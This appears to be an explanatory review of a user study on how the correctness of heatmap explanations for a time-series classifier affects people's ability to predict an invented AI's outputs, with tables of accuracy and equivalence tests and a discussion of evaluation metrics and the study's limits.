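The 200 participants, recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

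| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

The groups differed systematically only in how correct their heatmaps were, so the more correct heatmaps did help. But at 70% correctness, where most of the highlight was still in the right place, people did little better than guessing.

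### Which differences the data can confirm

If a study finds no statistically significant drop, there may be no drop, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend also testing whether the data can rule out a difference large enough to matter.

Baer and colleagues planned two such tests for each comparison before they collected any data. The first checked whether the less correct heatmaps lowered accuracy at all. The second checked whether the data ruled out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. The table shows the results, with changes in percentage points.

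| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Drop detected? | Drop of 10 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | No | No |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Yes | No |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Yes | No |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Yes | No |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No | Yes |

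The comparison between 85% and 100% is inconclusive because the data fit both a large drop and no drop, so the study is not evidence that slightly incorrect maps are harmless. The uncertainty is partly due to scores varying more than expected. The researchers chose the sample size by assuming a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in the fully correct group.

They think the results suggest a threshold between 70% and 100% correctness, below which people can no longer use the heatmaps. The evidence for a threshold seems weak, because the estimated drops in accuracy from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. Accuracy may have fallen steadily over that range.

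People's accuracy leveled off once heatmap correctness fell below 70%, but it had almost no room to fall further. People with 70% correct heatmaps scored 54.4%, so a further drop of 10 points would have put them well below chance. Ruling out such a drop therefore doesn't show that correctness stops mattering below 70% in tasks where people start from a higher score.

The second test also depends on how large a drop the researchers will tolerate. Axelsson (2025) writes in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that no rule of thumb can set this margin for every trial, and that it should reflect the consequences for the people affected. Two extra mistakes in 20 may be tolerable in an abstract puzzle, but probably not in reading scans. Axelsson also warns that poorly delivered treatments can make two groups look equivalent. Careless participants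 could have the same effect here, because people who click at random score about 50% whatever the heatmap shows. Baer and colleagues checked that participants understood the task, but they couldn't verify how hard people tried.

### Why correct heatmaps helped only some people

The fully correct group's average of 69.0% is misleading because its scores formed two clusters. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% correct heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%. Incorrect heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

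It isn't clear why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. They may have read the highlights and ignored the wavy line. Anyone who looked only at the position of the highlight could do no better than chance. *CoAX* reports similar behavior among 20 students who were asked to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers from tables of data. Some looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, and others became confused and stopped using the explanations.

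But this can explain only a few of the failures. When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used, just six people in the fully correct group described only the heatmap, while 28 had scored below 80%. Some of the rest may have needed more practice, since the whole study took a median of about 12 minutes. Some may also have applied the rule correctly and still made mistakes, because the random walk could partly hide the bump. It would help to know what score a person would have gotten by applying the rule perfectly.

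People who predicted well often couldn't describe the rule. Of the 23 who scored at least 80%, only 12 mentioned peaks or valleys. Nine named something else, such as a trend, and two said they had found no pattern. These 11 may have learned to match the shape under the highlight to a class without being able to describe it. The written answers were also short, and the two researchers who classified them initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

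These results weaken the case for treating forward simulation as a full measure of understanding. A person who can predict the model's output has learned something useful about it, but may be unable to say what the model relies on, which an auditor would need to do to report a fault.

### Feeling of understanding

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI works. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed or strongly agreed that they understood it. The figure was 40% with 70% correct heatmaps and 37% with 55% correct ones. Those 37% said they understood the AI even though their group as a whole could barely predict it and the practice round had shown them their mistakes.

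Some of them may have meant only that they knew the AI looked at the highlighted part. When asked for the rule, nine people in that group described only the heatmap. But a developer who reads "I understand how the AI works" on a questionnaire would probably take it to mean more.

Averaged over the four groups, the correlation between each rating and accuracy was at most 0.24. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the group shown fully correct explanations, but mostly close to zero in the other groups. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, because the ratings tracked accuracy best when the explanations were correct, and researchers usually don't know whether they are. The individual correlations are imprecise because each group had about 50 people, and the researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory.

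### What follows for removal metrics

Raising correctness from 55% to 70%, a large improvement, made no detectable difference to what people could do. This gives a reason to doubt papers that propose a new attribution method, which often report a small improvement on a removal metric and imply that users will benefit. Even when the explanations were perfectly correct, more than half of the participants stayed below 80%. A clearer display or some training in reading the map might have helped those people more than a better attribution method would.

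Small improvements can still matter, because they can add up. The study couldn't confirm a drop from 100% to 85%, but the drop from 100% to 70% was clear. Axelsson describes a similar danger in medicine, where each new treatment may be only slightly worse than the last, until the newest is much worse than the first.

A developer also can't use the results to judge what a particular gain on a removal metric is worth, because correctness here meant overlap with a known region, and overlap and removal scores can disagree. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) tested three attribution methods on trained networks, using eight artificial datasets, each with two classes that differed in the height or length of a planted feature. Overlap scores were better for the class with the taller or longer feature in seven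 of the eight datasets, but a removal score that compares the two removal orders was better for the other class in six. The average correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

The overlap score, rather than the removal score, may be the misleading one. When the planted feature was a stretch of line at a higher level, the maps seemed to concentrate on the points where the level changed. A network could classify the lines from those points alone, and a faithful map would then score poorly on overlap because it left out the rest of the stretch.

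### Limits of the experiment

Using an invented AI removed this difficulty because its rule was known exactly. It also removed the risk Baer warns of, that a trained model uses accidental differences between the classes instead of the planted feature.

But the invented AI was also always right, so a heatmap that correctly showed what the AI relied on also showed the right evidence for the task. With a flawed model such as the wolf classifier, a correct map can highlight features that are the wrong evidence for the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. That seems the most valuable next experiment because it would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when a map reveals it.

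The only error in the heatmaps was a slight sideways shift of the highlight. Real maps may instead have scattered highlights or highlight mostly edges, and people may cope better or worse with those errors. A sideways shift was also unusually harmful in this task, because the neighbouring stretch of line contained random bumps that looked like the real one. If a highlight on a photograph of a dog is 30% off target, people can still see that it is meant to be on the dog. People therefore probably need more correct explanations for some tasks than for others.

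Every participant saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the least correct heatmaps drew people away from the bump or just didn't help them find it. A group without heatmaps might also have scored near 50%, since the lines were designed to be hard to read without help.

Finally, four levels are too few to locate a threshold, if there is one. Testing more levels between 70% and 100%, with larger groups, would help to show whether this task has a threshold and where it is. Developers would still need to know where existing attribution methods fall on the scale, which depends on the metric they use to measure correctness.
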